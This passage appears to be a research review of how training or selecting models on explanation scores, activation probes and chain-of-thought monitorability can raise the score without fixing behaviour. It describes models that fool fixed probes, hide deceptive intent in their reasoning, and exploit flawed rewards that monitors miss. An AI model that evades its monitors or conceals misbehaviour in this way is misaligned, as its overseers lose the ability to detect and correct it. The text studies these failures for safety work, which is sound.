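The result depends on the normal distribution, particularly on how common extreme values are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write a measure as the true goal plus an independent error, and calculate the correlation between the measure and the goal among the candidates with the highest measure. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, this correlation shrinks towards zero very slowly but stays positive, so stricter selection continues to help.

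With other distributions, stricter selection can become useless or harmful. If the goal has a limited range and the error follows an exponential distribution, the correlation reaches zero at some point and further selection achieves nothing. If the error follows a power law, under which extreme values are much more common, the correlation becomes negative. Suppose m is the minimum measure that a candidate needs, g is its true value, and β describes how quickly large errors become rare. For a high enough minimum, the average measure of the candidates that pass is

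m + (m − g)/(β − 2)

A candidate with a lower true value needs a larger error to pass selection. If errors follow a power law, the larger the error needed, the more the actual error tends to exceed it. As selection gets stricter, the expected true value of the selected candidates therefore rises at first, then falls back to what it would be without selection. If extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, the score instead becomes an excellent guide to true value among the top-scoring candidates.

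El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated 100,000 versions of an algorithm that recommends content. They chose among these using a measure that underestimated how addicted users would become. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, but the version that scored highest on it had a true value of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

The calculation also assumes that the score is equally noisy for safe and unsafe models. Suppose that importance mass averages 0.5 for sound X-ray classifiers, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 0.4 for classifiers that use a shortcut, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If both distributions are normal, a minimum score of 0.5 admits half of the sound classifiers and a quarter of the others. A minimum of 0.7 admits about one in 30,000 sound classifiers but one in 44 of the others. *Embedded Agency* uses the term extremal Goodhart for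 this pattern, in which a score that is a reasonable guide in its ordinary range becomes a very poor one at the extreme.

Finally, no method of selection can help unless the candidates differ in safety. If a developer trains 100 classifiers in the same way on the same X-rays, all of them may depend on the metal token.

### Choosing a text classifier by plausibility

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, chose models partly by their explanations. For each task, they produced a range of candidates by varying the weight of two losses. The first was the usual prediction loss, and the second trained the model to recognise the class from the words people had marked as evidence and to respond less to random words from the same text. They did not use attributions in either loss, because they did not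 want to teach the model to influence the explanation method.

They then plotted each candidate's accuracy against its agreement score, which was high when LIME gave marked words more attribution than unmarked ones. No candidate was best on both, so they picked one using what they called "good judgment". For a small language model that detects hate speech, they picked from 30 candidates. Compared with the model with ordinary training, their pick had an agreement score 1.1 percentage points higher and accuracy 0.8 points lower. Across nine combinations of model and data, agreement rose by between 0.4 and 7 points. Accuracy changed by less than one point in eight of them but fell by 9.4 points in the other, a simple word-count model for hate speech.

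The researchers also tested the hate-speech candidates on a different collection of tweets, where the chosen model did 0.47 points better than the ordinary one. Another candidate had a slightly smaller gain in agreement, 0.97 points, but did 1.32 points better than the ordinary model on the new tweets, though its accuracy on the original data was 3.64 points lower. Ranking these two candidates by agreement therefore put them in the wrong order for the new tweets, although both beat the ordinary model.

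Agreement and performance on the new tweets generally rose together across the candidates, but the comparison involved training as well as selection. All the candidates except the ordinary model had trained on the marked words to some degree, and the weight on that training could have improved both. The experiment does not show whether agreement would help a developer choose among models trained with the same weight. Resck and colleagues also picked their models using the test results, so the reported gains are probably a little too high.

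### Using a test after training or during it

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that selecting models with a test is much safer than training them on it. In its example, 10 per cent of the available training methods produce an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as its developers intend. The test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. Of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned would pass, so a developer who discards every model that fails ends up with an aligned one half the time.

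Now suppose the training loss includes a penalty for failing the test, and a small change to a misaligned model's weights is enough to make it pass. Training will then probably make that change, and the chance of an aligned model stays at 10 per cent. The post compares this with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One asks strangers to translate a sentence. The other announces the sentence in advance on a poster, so anyone can look up the translation.

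Selection has its own limits. In this example, a developer would train between five and six models on average to get one that passes. The post also acknowledges that if only 1 per cent of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, selection raises the chance of an aligned model only to 2 per cent.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that training can also increase the number of good models. It uses Bayes' rule in the form

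odds after passing = (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models) × odds before the test

In the original example, the odds that a passing model is aligned are 9 × 1/9 = 1, or even. Suppose that training on the test makes every model pass but also makes 60 per cent of them aligned. The ratio of pass rates falls to 1, so the test is useless, but the odds rise to 1.5 and the developer is better off. Right-reasons training on the decoy digits similarly succeeded in removing the shortcut, although the gradients it trained on could no longer serve as an independent check.

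The two posts therefore disagree about how often training on a test improves the model itself. As a compromise, the reply suggests using a good test on trial models to learn which training methods work, then using the best method for the final model. Explanation scores suit this approach when models take little compute to train, but the developer is still selecting by score, so the earlier calculation applies to the training methods.

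### A shortcut with almost no gradient

A simple model shows how training can improve a score while leaving behaviour alone. Let s be 1 if an X-ray contains the metal token and −1 if it does not. Suppose the classifier's logit, the number that it converts into a probability, is

z = 10 tanh(10 s)

The function tanh rises steeply from −1 to 1 around zero and is almost flat elsewhere. With the token, the logit is almost exactly 10 and the probability of pneumonia is 0.99995. Without it, the logit is −10 and the probability is 0.00005. The classifier depends completely on the token. Yet the gradient at both values of s is

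dz/ds = 100/cosh²(10) ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁷

A second classifier, with z = 10 s, gives almost the same probabilities for every X-ray because s is always 1 or −1, but its gradient is 10. The right-reasons loss penalises the squared gradient, so the penalty is about 100 for the second classifier and less than a trillionth for the first. Training with this penalty therefore favours the first classifier, even though it is just as unsafe.

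The agreement score changes just as much. Suppose both classifiers also respond weakly to the lesion, with a gradient of 0.1. The lesion then receives more than 99.999 per cent of the importance mass in the first classifier and 1 per cent in the second.

If developers trained a classifier without regard to gradients, a small gradient for the token might well be good evidence that the classifier ignores it. Training on the gradient destroys that evidence because it favours classifiers that have a small gradient but still use the token, which would otherwise be rare. The trained network in Heo and colleagues' study, whose decision boundary curved between the training points, had a milder form of the same fault. This fault may also help explain why agreement rose much more than accuracy in Dembinsky and colleagues' experiments.

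A score can also fail because it never had a causal link with the behaviour. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Long answers may tend to be good because informative answers are long, but selecting for length need not make answers more informative. The attention heads that predicted the nesting rule without helping the model apply it would be an equally poor training target.

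### Higher scores for the same explanations

Developers might hope to detect such failures by measuring the faithfulness of the explanations. But faithfulness scores can also rise without any real improvement, as Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, demonstrated with two standard measures for text classifiers. Both treat the words with the highest attributions as the explanation and measure the model's confidence in its original prediction:

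comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the explanation words

sufficiency = confidence on the explanation words alone − confidence on the full text

Both should be high if the explanation contains the words that matter. Their sum cannot exceed 1.

The weakness of these measures is that they test the model on incomplete texts, which look unlike ordinary ones. The researchers built a system around each classifier that behaved differently on incomplete texts but normally left the classifier's predictions and explanations for complete texts unchanged. The table gives the results for film reviews, where the classifier's F1 score was 92.4 in every case.

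| Source of the explanation | Comprehensiveness, before | Comprehensiveness, after | Sum of both, before | Sum of both, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

After optimisation, random words scored higher than any real explanation method had beforehand. Results were similar on four other text datasets, although the F1 score fell by up to 1.5 points on two of them.

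Hsia and colleagues also examined EVAL-X, a measure meant to catch explanations that just encode the classifier's answer. It trains a separate model on texts with random words missing and checks whether that model can predict the label from the explanation. The researchers produced explanations from the predicted label and general word statistics, without looking at how the classifier reached its answer. With ten words per explanation, the separate model was right 83.7 per cent of the time, close enough to the classifier's 92.5 per cent to pass the test, and with 100 words the gap almost disappeared.

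These experiments concern the quality of explanations, not the safety of models. Because the researchers set out to raise the scores, the experiments do not show that ordinary training would find the same solutions. Hsia and colleagues argue that this limitation does not matter, because a good benchmark should improve the technology when people try hard to do well on it. Their example is ImageNet, where reducing the error rate required real advances in computer vision. People can also deliberately train models to produce misleading explanations.

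### Evaluation measures as training losses

Optimising a measure also exposes details that hardly matter when people only use it for evaluation. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) introduced a way to directly optimise explanations for a chosen mixture of properties, such as faithfulness and robustness (similar inputs having similar explanations).

In *Optimizing Explanations*, Raedler, Tadesse and colleagues compared several robustness measures as losses while holding faithfulness constant. They had not expected the choice of measure to matter much, but it led to very different explanations, particularly for inputs with many features. They traced the differences to measures that evaluate a whole set of explanations together. An optimiser can satisfy such a measure overall while producing inconsistent or otherwise undesirable explanations for particular inputs.

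Explanation scores that average over many inputs could have the same weakness. Training can raise average importance mass from 0.4 to 0.5 by improving the scores on X-rays that were already easy and leaving those with the token unchanged. A loss that limits the error on each input would prevent this.

Which loss does best also depends on the score. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) trained image classifiers to place their attributions inside boxes around objects. The loss that did best on a version of importance mass did not do best on IoU.

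Similarly, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that optimising one measure of faithfulness in language models does not reliably improve the others. In one case, even the targeted measure rose by only 0.003, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

A developer can raise a score without changing the model by changing the explanation method. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that for any measure of explanations, someone can define a method that gets the best possible score on it.

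### Checking with a different explanation method

One proposed remedy is to train with one explanation method and evaluate with another. This works well in the flat-gradient example. Integrated gradients with a baseline of s = 0 follow the path through the steep part of the function, so they give the token an attribution of 10, the full change in the logit. Occlusion that replaces the token with a normal background would also reveal that the logit depends on the token.

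Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, tried this on Decoy MNIST, a set of digit images with a grey square in one corner. Their wrong-reason score is the percentage of the square's pixels that an explanation highlights, so lower is better. The table shows this score for four explanation methods, along with accuracy when the squares' shades are random. A network trained without the squares reached 98.8 per cent accuracy.

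| Training | Accuracy (%) | Gradients | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.9 | 23.1 | 38.7 | 41.3 | 59.8 |
| Right-reasons loss | 98.8 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 32.1 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM maps | 97.4 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 21.0 | 33.3 |
| Extra corrected examples | 98.9 | 7.3 | 14.7 | 19.0 | 36.9 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 21.9 | 46.8 | 40.3 | 53.8 |
| Three explanation losses combined | 98.3 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 27.9 |

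The right-reasons loss, which penalises gradients, reduced the score for gradients to zero but left LIME's at 32.1. The network was as accurate as one that had never seen the squares, which suggests that it no longer relied on them. Friedrich and colleagues instead take the LIME score as a sign that the network still relies on wrong reasons. But LIME's score was about as high after training on extra corrected examples, which does not optimise any explanation. Much of the remaining score may therefore be an error in LIME rather than a result of the network relying on the squares. The comparison does not include LIME's score for the network trained without squares, which would help to settle this.

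The scores gave a clearer false alarm for HINT, which rewards attribution on the digit. HINT raised accuracy from 78.9 to 96.6 per cent, but its wrong-reason scores stayed close to the ordinary network's, and the Grad-CAM score got worse. A developer relying on these scores would have rejected a network that had largely stopped depending on the squares.

The second explanation method also has to differ enough from the first. Scores for integrated gradients fell to zero along with those for plain gradients under the right-reasons loss, so they added no independent evidence in this experiment. Friedrich and colleagues recommend training on several explanation methods at once, which lowered most of the scores further. But accuracy was slightly lower than with the right-reasons loss alone, and each method used in training leaves one fewer for checking the result. A held-out method also gradually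 becomes less useful as a check if a developer keeps adjusting the training until that method gives a good score.

### Changing the suspected cue

A more direct remedy is to change the cue and observe the model's output. In the flat-gradient example, changing s from −1 to 1 reveals the dependence regardless of the gradient. The accuracy figures in the Decoy MNIST experiment came from the same kind of test, which showed that HINT had worked.

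Of the proposed remedies, these tests have the strongest evidence because they measure the behaviour itself. Dembinsky and colleagues found in their own tests that a gain in robustness, reliance on the evidence, plausibility or faithfulness did not reliably bring gains in the others, so they recommend evaluating each separately.

Hsia and colleagues show that a model can treat visibly incomplete inputs differently from ordinary ones, so its response to an X-ray with a black rectangle over the hospital's token might not predict its response at another hospital. Replacing the token with another hospital's produces a more natural image. Where possible, a developer should also hold back some of the changed images when choosing training settings, because otherwise the test becomes a selection target too.

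The main limitation is still that the developer has to suspect the cue first, which explanation scores seemed to make unnecessary.

### Rationales based on physics

The third remedy is to base the rationale on a scientific theory instead of a person's outline. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (Talies, Breitbarth and Melching, 2025) tested this on networks that locate the tip of a crack in a sheet of aluminium alloy. The input shows how far each point on the surface has moved under load. To calculate where the stress was high, the researchers fitted an established formula for the stress around a crack tip to each input.

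The researchers first trained the networks normally, then added a loss that rewarded similarity between a Grad-CAM-type map and a target. One physical target marked every point above a certain stress equally, and another faded gradually with the stress. For comparison, two misleading targets directed attention to corners of the image. They trained ten networks with each target and ten without one.

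Reliability is the share of unfamiliar inputs on which a network marked exactly one connected region as the crack tip. The table shows it for a specimen much larger than the one used in training. Faithfulness error measures how much of the output remains after the pixels that the explanation ranks highest are removed, so lower is better.

| Target for the explanation | Validation loss | Reliability, larger specimen | Faithfulness error, before | Faithfulness error, after |
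|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stress region, marked equally | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| High-stress region, fading gradually | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Square in one corner | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Two corners, fading gradually | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| None | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The best result supports the remedy. Reliability was 0.94 with the equally marked region and 0.86 without a target, and the explanations became more faithful. But the gradual target, which came from the same formula, had the lowest average reliability of all, and its reliability varied widely between the ten networks. A developer could not have seen this from validation loss, which was the same for both physical targets, but faithfulness would have pointed to the worse one.

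The networks given the misleading targets could partly match them and still locate crack tips about as well as the networks without a target. A map that matches its target is therefore weak evidence that the target contains the right information. Faithfulness got worse with both misleading targets, so a separate faithfulness check would have given some warning in this case.

Reliability is also a limited measure of success, because a network counts as reliable even if it marks a single region in the wrong place. The researchers had no labels for the larger specimen, so they could not check whether the marked positions were correct there. Talies and colleagues acknowledge that suitable domain knowledge is scarce. No comparable formula gives the location of pneumonia in an X-ray, so the developer of classifiers A and B would still need a radiologist to outline it.

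## Training language models on probes and on their written reasoning

Most of the experiments so far measured accuracy, which is only a stand-in for safety. Researchers can measure harmfulness and honesty more directly in language models, and several groups have trained these models on a single number. Some use the output of a probe fitted to the model's activations, and others use a measure of how much the reasoning a model writes before its answer reveals about that answer.

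These numbers differ from summaries of attributions. A probe detects whether the activations carry information about a property, but not which part of the input the information came from or whether the model uses it. Written reasoning is part of the model's output, and it can leave out whatever determined the answer. As with an agreement score, training on any of these numbers can improve the number without improving the behaviour.

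### How probe-guided fine-tuning works

In probe-guided fine-tuning, a developer fits a probe, then trains the model with the probe's output added to the loss. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this for harmfulness and honesty.

For harmfulness, the researchers took 750 harmful and 750 harmless responses from a labelled collection called BeaverTails. They ran the model on these and recorded the activations h of one layer at every token (a word or piece of a word). The simplest probe they used is linear:

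z = w · h + b

They fitted the weights w and the constant b so that z is positive for tokens in harmful responses and negative for tokens in harmless ones.

At each training step, the model wrote responses to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts. The researchers computed z for every token of these responses and updated the model to reduce

average of max(0, 1 + z) + β × drift

The first term is zero once z is −1 or lower for every token, so they are all on the harmless side with some margin. Drift measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary instructions have moved from the original model's, and β sets its weight. The loss includes no examples of how to answer a harmful request.

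After each update, the researchers either left the probe as it was or refitted it by running the same 1,500 labelled responses through the updated model and adjusting w and b to the new activations. They also tried a detector with 16 probes that use a non-linear transformation of the activations. This detector flags a token if any probe gives a positive value.

### Fixed and updated probes

The researchers needed models that comply with harmful requests, so they chose Mistral 7B Instruct, which lacks a moderation mechanism, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose tendency to refuse they had removed. They scored answers to 40 new harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more usable harmful content. They then fitted a new linear probe to each finished model and measured how well it separated harmful from harmless responses.

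| Training | Harmfulness, Mistral | Harmfulness, Llama | AUROC of new probe, Mistral | AUROC of new probe, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| One fixed probe | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| One updated probe | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 16 fixed probes | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 16 updated probes | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

With fixed probes, the probe term of the loss fell to zero but the models kept giving harmful answers, an example of Goodhart's law. The activations for harmful and harmless responses had shifted together across the probe's boundary. They were as easy to tell apart as before, but the old boundary no longer separated them. A probe that is updated during training follows the activations, so shifting them all in one direction does little to reduce the loss. The updated linear probes turned by up to about 90 degrees from their original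 direction.

The new probes did about equally well on the models that still gave harmful answers and on those that had largely stopped. Their AUROC therefore indicates whether harmfulness is still detectable in the activations, but doesn't measure how the model behaves. The test also used responses from BeaverTails instead of the trained models, so it does not show that a new probe would catch the harmful answers these models still give.

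The safer models explicitly refused at most 1 per cent of harmful requests. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model said that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other responses looked like compliance but contained nothing usable, and many were disrupted text, particularly from Mistral. Some of the fall in harmfulness therefore came from useless answers. The researchers only selected models that kept at least 95 per cent of their average performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, so the damage did not extend to ordinary tasks.

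The training also withstood the researchers' attempt to undo it. The method that had removed Llama's refusals raised the standard Llama model's harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.76, but it changed the harmfulness of the models trained with updated probes by between −0.03 and 0.07. Removing refusals has less effect on a model that doesn't depend on refusing to avoid harmful output.

In the honesty experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B, which reasons before it answers. They fitted the probes to examples of a model lying on instruction, then tested the trained model on 100 questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark that checks whether a model's answer under pressure contradicts the belief it states when asked plainly. The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one updated probe, to 0.70 with 16 non-linear probes and to 0.75 with a set of linear ones. The trained model's answers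 were coherent. For example, when asked for evidence that the Tyrannosaurus rex never existed, it challenged the request instead of inventing evidence.

The measured honesty gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same MASK questions to choose the best stage of each training run. New probes for dishonesty still had an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99 on data like those used to fit them, but on MASK itself a probe reached only 0.69 to 0.72 after training. It had reached only 0.73 before training, so a developer could not have relied on it to find dishonest answers even then.

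### Preference training and direct penalties

The result also depends on how the probe is used in training. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compared two methods on Gemma-3-1B, a small language model. In preference training, the model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 toxic comments, and the probe picked the least toxic and the most toxic. The model was then trained to favour the least toxic response over the most toxic one. In supervised training, the model learned to imitate toxic comments, with a penalty when a fixed probe detected toxicity in its activations. This was meant to let the model learn from toxic data without becoming much more toxic.

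| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier picks the pairs | 11% | 0.770 |
| Preference, one probe picks the pairs | 14% | 0.926 |
| Preference, ten probes pick the pairs | 15% | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.958 |
| Supervised, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.973 |
| Supervised, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.957 |

The untrained model gave toxic responses 22 or 23 per cent of the time. Preference training with a probe reduced this rate. Supervised training increased it, and the penalty hardly limited the increase. Each rate comes from 100 prompts and a single training run, so the difference between 38 and 35 per cent is only three responses and could easily be due to chance.

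Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training preserved the probes' accuracy because the model needs the features that distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. Accuracy may also have held up because the probe picked the pairs from the original model's responses before training began, so the model could not get a better label by shifting its activations. Under the supervised penalty, such a shift reduced the loss directly, and the single training probe's AUROC was lower than after training without a penalty (0.942 against 0.974). Neither explanation accounts for the low AUROC after training with the text classifier, a result Wehner and Fritz had not expected.

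### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

A developer can also monitor a model's written reasoning, usually with a second language model that looks for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how reliably such a monitor succeeds. Training a model directly against a monitor can make its reasoning less revealing without removing the misbehaviour. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, therefore trained without a monitor and rewarded reasoning for the information it gives about the answer.

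For each prompt, the model writes several pieces of reasoning, each followed by an answer. The training procedure then computes how probable each answer would be after every one of these pieces of reasoning:

reward = (1/length of answer) × ln [probability after its own reasoning / average probability after all the reasoning]

Suppose we compare two pieces of reasoning, and an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own and 0.2 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, before dividing by length. If the probability is 0.8 after both, the reward is zero, because the reasoning gives no information about which answer will follow.

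A model could in principle earn this reward by inventing a private code. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues limited how far the model's answer probabilities could move from the original model's, given the same reasoning. They also capped the reward for already informative reasoning, so that training concentrated on the least informative cases.

In one experiment, a language model rated reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer) and for legibility, and the score was the geometric mean of the two. Training GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly had lowered its score on difficult science questions from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56 per cent of this loss and kept 80 per cent of the reduction in length. However, a control that simply rewarded longer reasoning was also competitive.

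The evidence from safety tests is stronger. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model separately on three collections of harmful requests. A monitor then read part of the model's reasoning and predicted whether the answer would be unsafe, and a linear probe made the same prediction from the model's activations. The table shows percentages. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe answers, so guessing would give 50.

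| Test | Unsafe answers, before → after | Monitor's balanced accuracy, before → after | Probe's balanced accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 25.7 → 19.0 | 63.8 → 74.6 | 71.4 → 80.2 |
| StrongREJECT | 31.1 → 22.4 | 68.1 → 73.4 | 74.1 → 77.1 |
| SORRY-Bench | 21.9 → 22.8 | 64.5 → 69.8 | 68.5 → 73.6 |

These gains came partly from more consistent reasoning. Before training, the model more often wrote a plan to comply with a harmful request and then gave a safe answer, which misled the monitor. Length does not explain the gains, because the reasoning became shorter, and the control that rewarded length made the monitor less accurate on all three tests.

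Safety was not part of the reward, yet unsafe answers became less common on two of the tests. On SORRY-Bench, they became easier to predict but no less common. When Anwar and colleagues removed the limit on how much the answers could change, only 3.7 per cent of answers on HarmBench were unsafe, but the probe's balanced accuracy fell to 60.0, well below its level before training. The safest model on this test was therefore the hardest to monitor with a probe, although the accuracy estimate is also less certain because so few answers were unsafe.

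Another experiment used a customer-support model that earlier training had taught to deny product defects and to hide this intention in its reasoning. The new training reduced denials from 55.6 to 24.5 per cent of the cases with a defect. The monitor caught 93.1 per cent of the remaining deceptive answers, compared with 39.5 per cent of deceptive answers before the new training. Anwar and colleagues call the change in behaviour "replacement" and the greater openness about the remaining deception "revelation". A monitorability score rises in both cases, so a developer also has to measure the behaviour to know which has occurred.

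### Rewarding disclosure

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, trained models to disclose what had influenced their answers. They added something to each prompt, such as a suggested answer, a request to give a wrong answer or an incentive to deceive. One of their three methods used this reward:

| | Reasoning cites the addition as a reason for the target answer | Reasoning does not |
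|---|---|---|
| Model gives the target answer | +4 | −2 |
| Model does not give it | −2 | 0 |

When a prompt gives the model an incentive to deceive, the target answer is the deceptive one. A model that deceives and explains why in its reasoning receives a reward of 4, while one that ignores the incentive and answers honestly receives 0. The reward therefore encourages disclosure, but on these prompts it can also encourage deception.

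One test prompt asked how to market an app that collects users' data, and warned that downloads might suffer unless it was advertised as private. The original model rejected the deception in its reasoning but promoted privacy in its answer anyway. After each kind of training, the model still promoted privacy, but its reasoning cited the pressure for downloads. All three monitors detected this influence every time, after almost always missing it before training.

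Fu and colleagues also examined how to score such monitors. A monitor should detect the answers that the addition caused, but some of the target answers would have occurred without it. Let T be the share of target answers that the monitor flags, and R the fraction by which the rate of target answers falls when the addition is removed. The share of caused answers that the monitor detects then lies between

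max(0, (T + R − 1)/R) and min(1, T/R)

Suppose the model gives the target answer 80 per cent of the time with the addition and 40 per cent without it, so R is 0.5, and the monitor flags 60 per cent of these answers. The upper bound is 1 and the lower bound is 0.2. Earlier work used the upper bound, which would give the monitor a perfect score here even if it missed four-fifths of the answers that matter.

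The researchers multiplied each bound by the monitor's accuracy on the other answers and compared the resulting scores before and after training. Across three models, three training methods and three monitors, the upper-bound score rose in all 27 comparisons and the lower-bound score rose in 26. The gains ranged from almost nothing to 30.5 points out of 100. Fu and colleagues say that higher scores do not establish that the reasoning is more faithful.

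Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measured both disclosure and behaviour in models they trained with flawed rewards, such as one that rewarded code for passing some tests but failing others. The models learned to exploit the flaws in 87 per cent of their responses on average, but they usually continued to discuss the stated task in their reasoning. A monitor flagged only 18 per cent of the exploits, although no monitor was used in training.

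To fix this, the researchers first have a language model compare high-reward and low-reward responses and describe what seems to earn a high reward. They then repeat the training with this description in half of the prompts, and teach the model to produce the resulting reasoning without the description. On a scale from 0 to 1, one monitorability score rose from 0.13 to 0.37 and another from 0.17 to 0.59. After this training, the monitor flagged 85 per cent of the exploits. In one case the model wrote in its reasoning, "We need to produce buggy solution".

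Monitorability improved greatly, but the rate of exploitation fell only from 0.87 to 0.79, and most of that fall came from one of the nine combinations of model and task. A developer can still use the monitor's reports to correct the reward, but the higher score does not mean the model is safer. The monitor also raised more false alarms on some correctly trained models, so the score can overstate how useful disclosure is in practice.

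### The dispute over training on interpretability signals

Many AI safety researchers object to using probes and similar tools in training at all. Byrnes (2026) quotes two influential versions of the objection in the post *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "the most forbidden technique". He argued that developers need these tools to discover misbehaviour, and that training on them destroys their value where it matters most.

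This argument is particularly strong because developers need an independent check. If they train only on a model's answers, they can still examine its reasoning, and then its activations. But if they train on the activations and the bad behaviour seems to disappear, they may have no deeper evidence for judging whether it is gone or just hidden.

Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, replies that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and that it is an empirical question whether internals are a worse proxy than answers. Internals might let developers specify things that they cannot specify using answers, such as whether a model behaved well only because it detected that someone was watching. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a post from March 2026, similarly objects that current methods define only what a good output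 is. Nanda adds that interpretability tools are not yet reliable enough for audits to depend on, so developers have less to lose than the objection assumes.

Some proposals try to avoid the conflict between training and monitoring. *Intentional Design*, an essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes using interpretability tools to shape what a model learns from each piece of data, without working against what training is meant to teach. Nanda makes the related point that when a model has an easy, desirable alternative to the bad behaviour, the tool only has to be harder to fool than the alternative is to learn. Byrnes accepts the objection for language models, but suggests a different design that stores beliefs and desires separately. The tool would read the beliefs, and its signal would change only the desires, so training would not directly alter what the tool reads. Byrnes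 acknowledges that such a system could still learn to repeat a deceptive plan that the tool happened to miss.

The results with updated probes count against an absolute ban. Nanda expected regular refitting to make training more effective but to leave models that probes can no longer read. Refitting did make training more effective, but probes could still read the models after 50 updates for harmfulness and 30 for honesty. These runs are too short to rule out Nanda's concern that continued refitting would eventually break the probes. When the researchers fitted a completely new probe after every update, some later layers did become harder to read.

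The experiments do not provide the independent check needed to answer the objection. The final test used new linear probes, but training had also used linear probes and closely related detectors. The researchers also knew that behaviour had improved because they could read and score the answers. The objection matters most for a model that behaves well whenever anyone tests it, because its answers would look the same whether training had removed the problem or hidden it.
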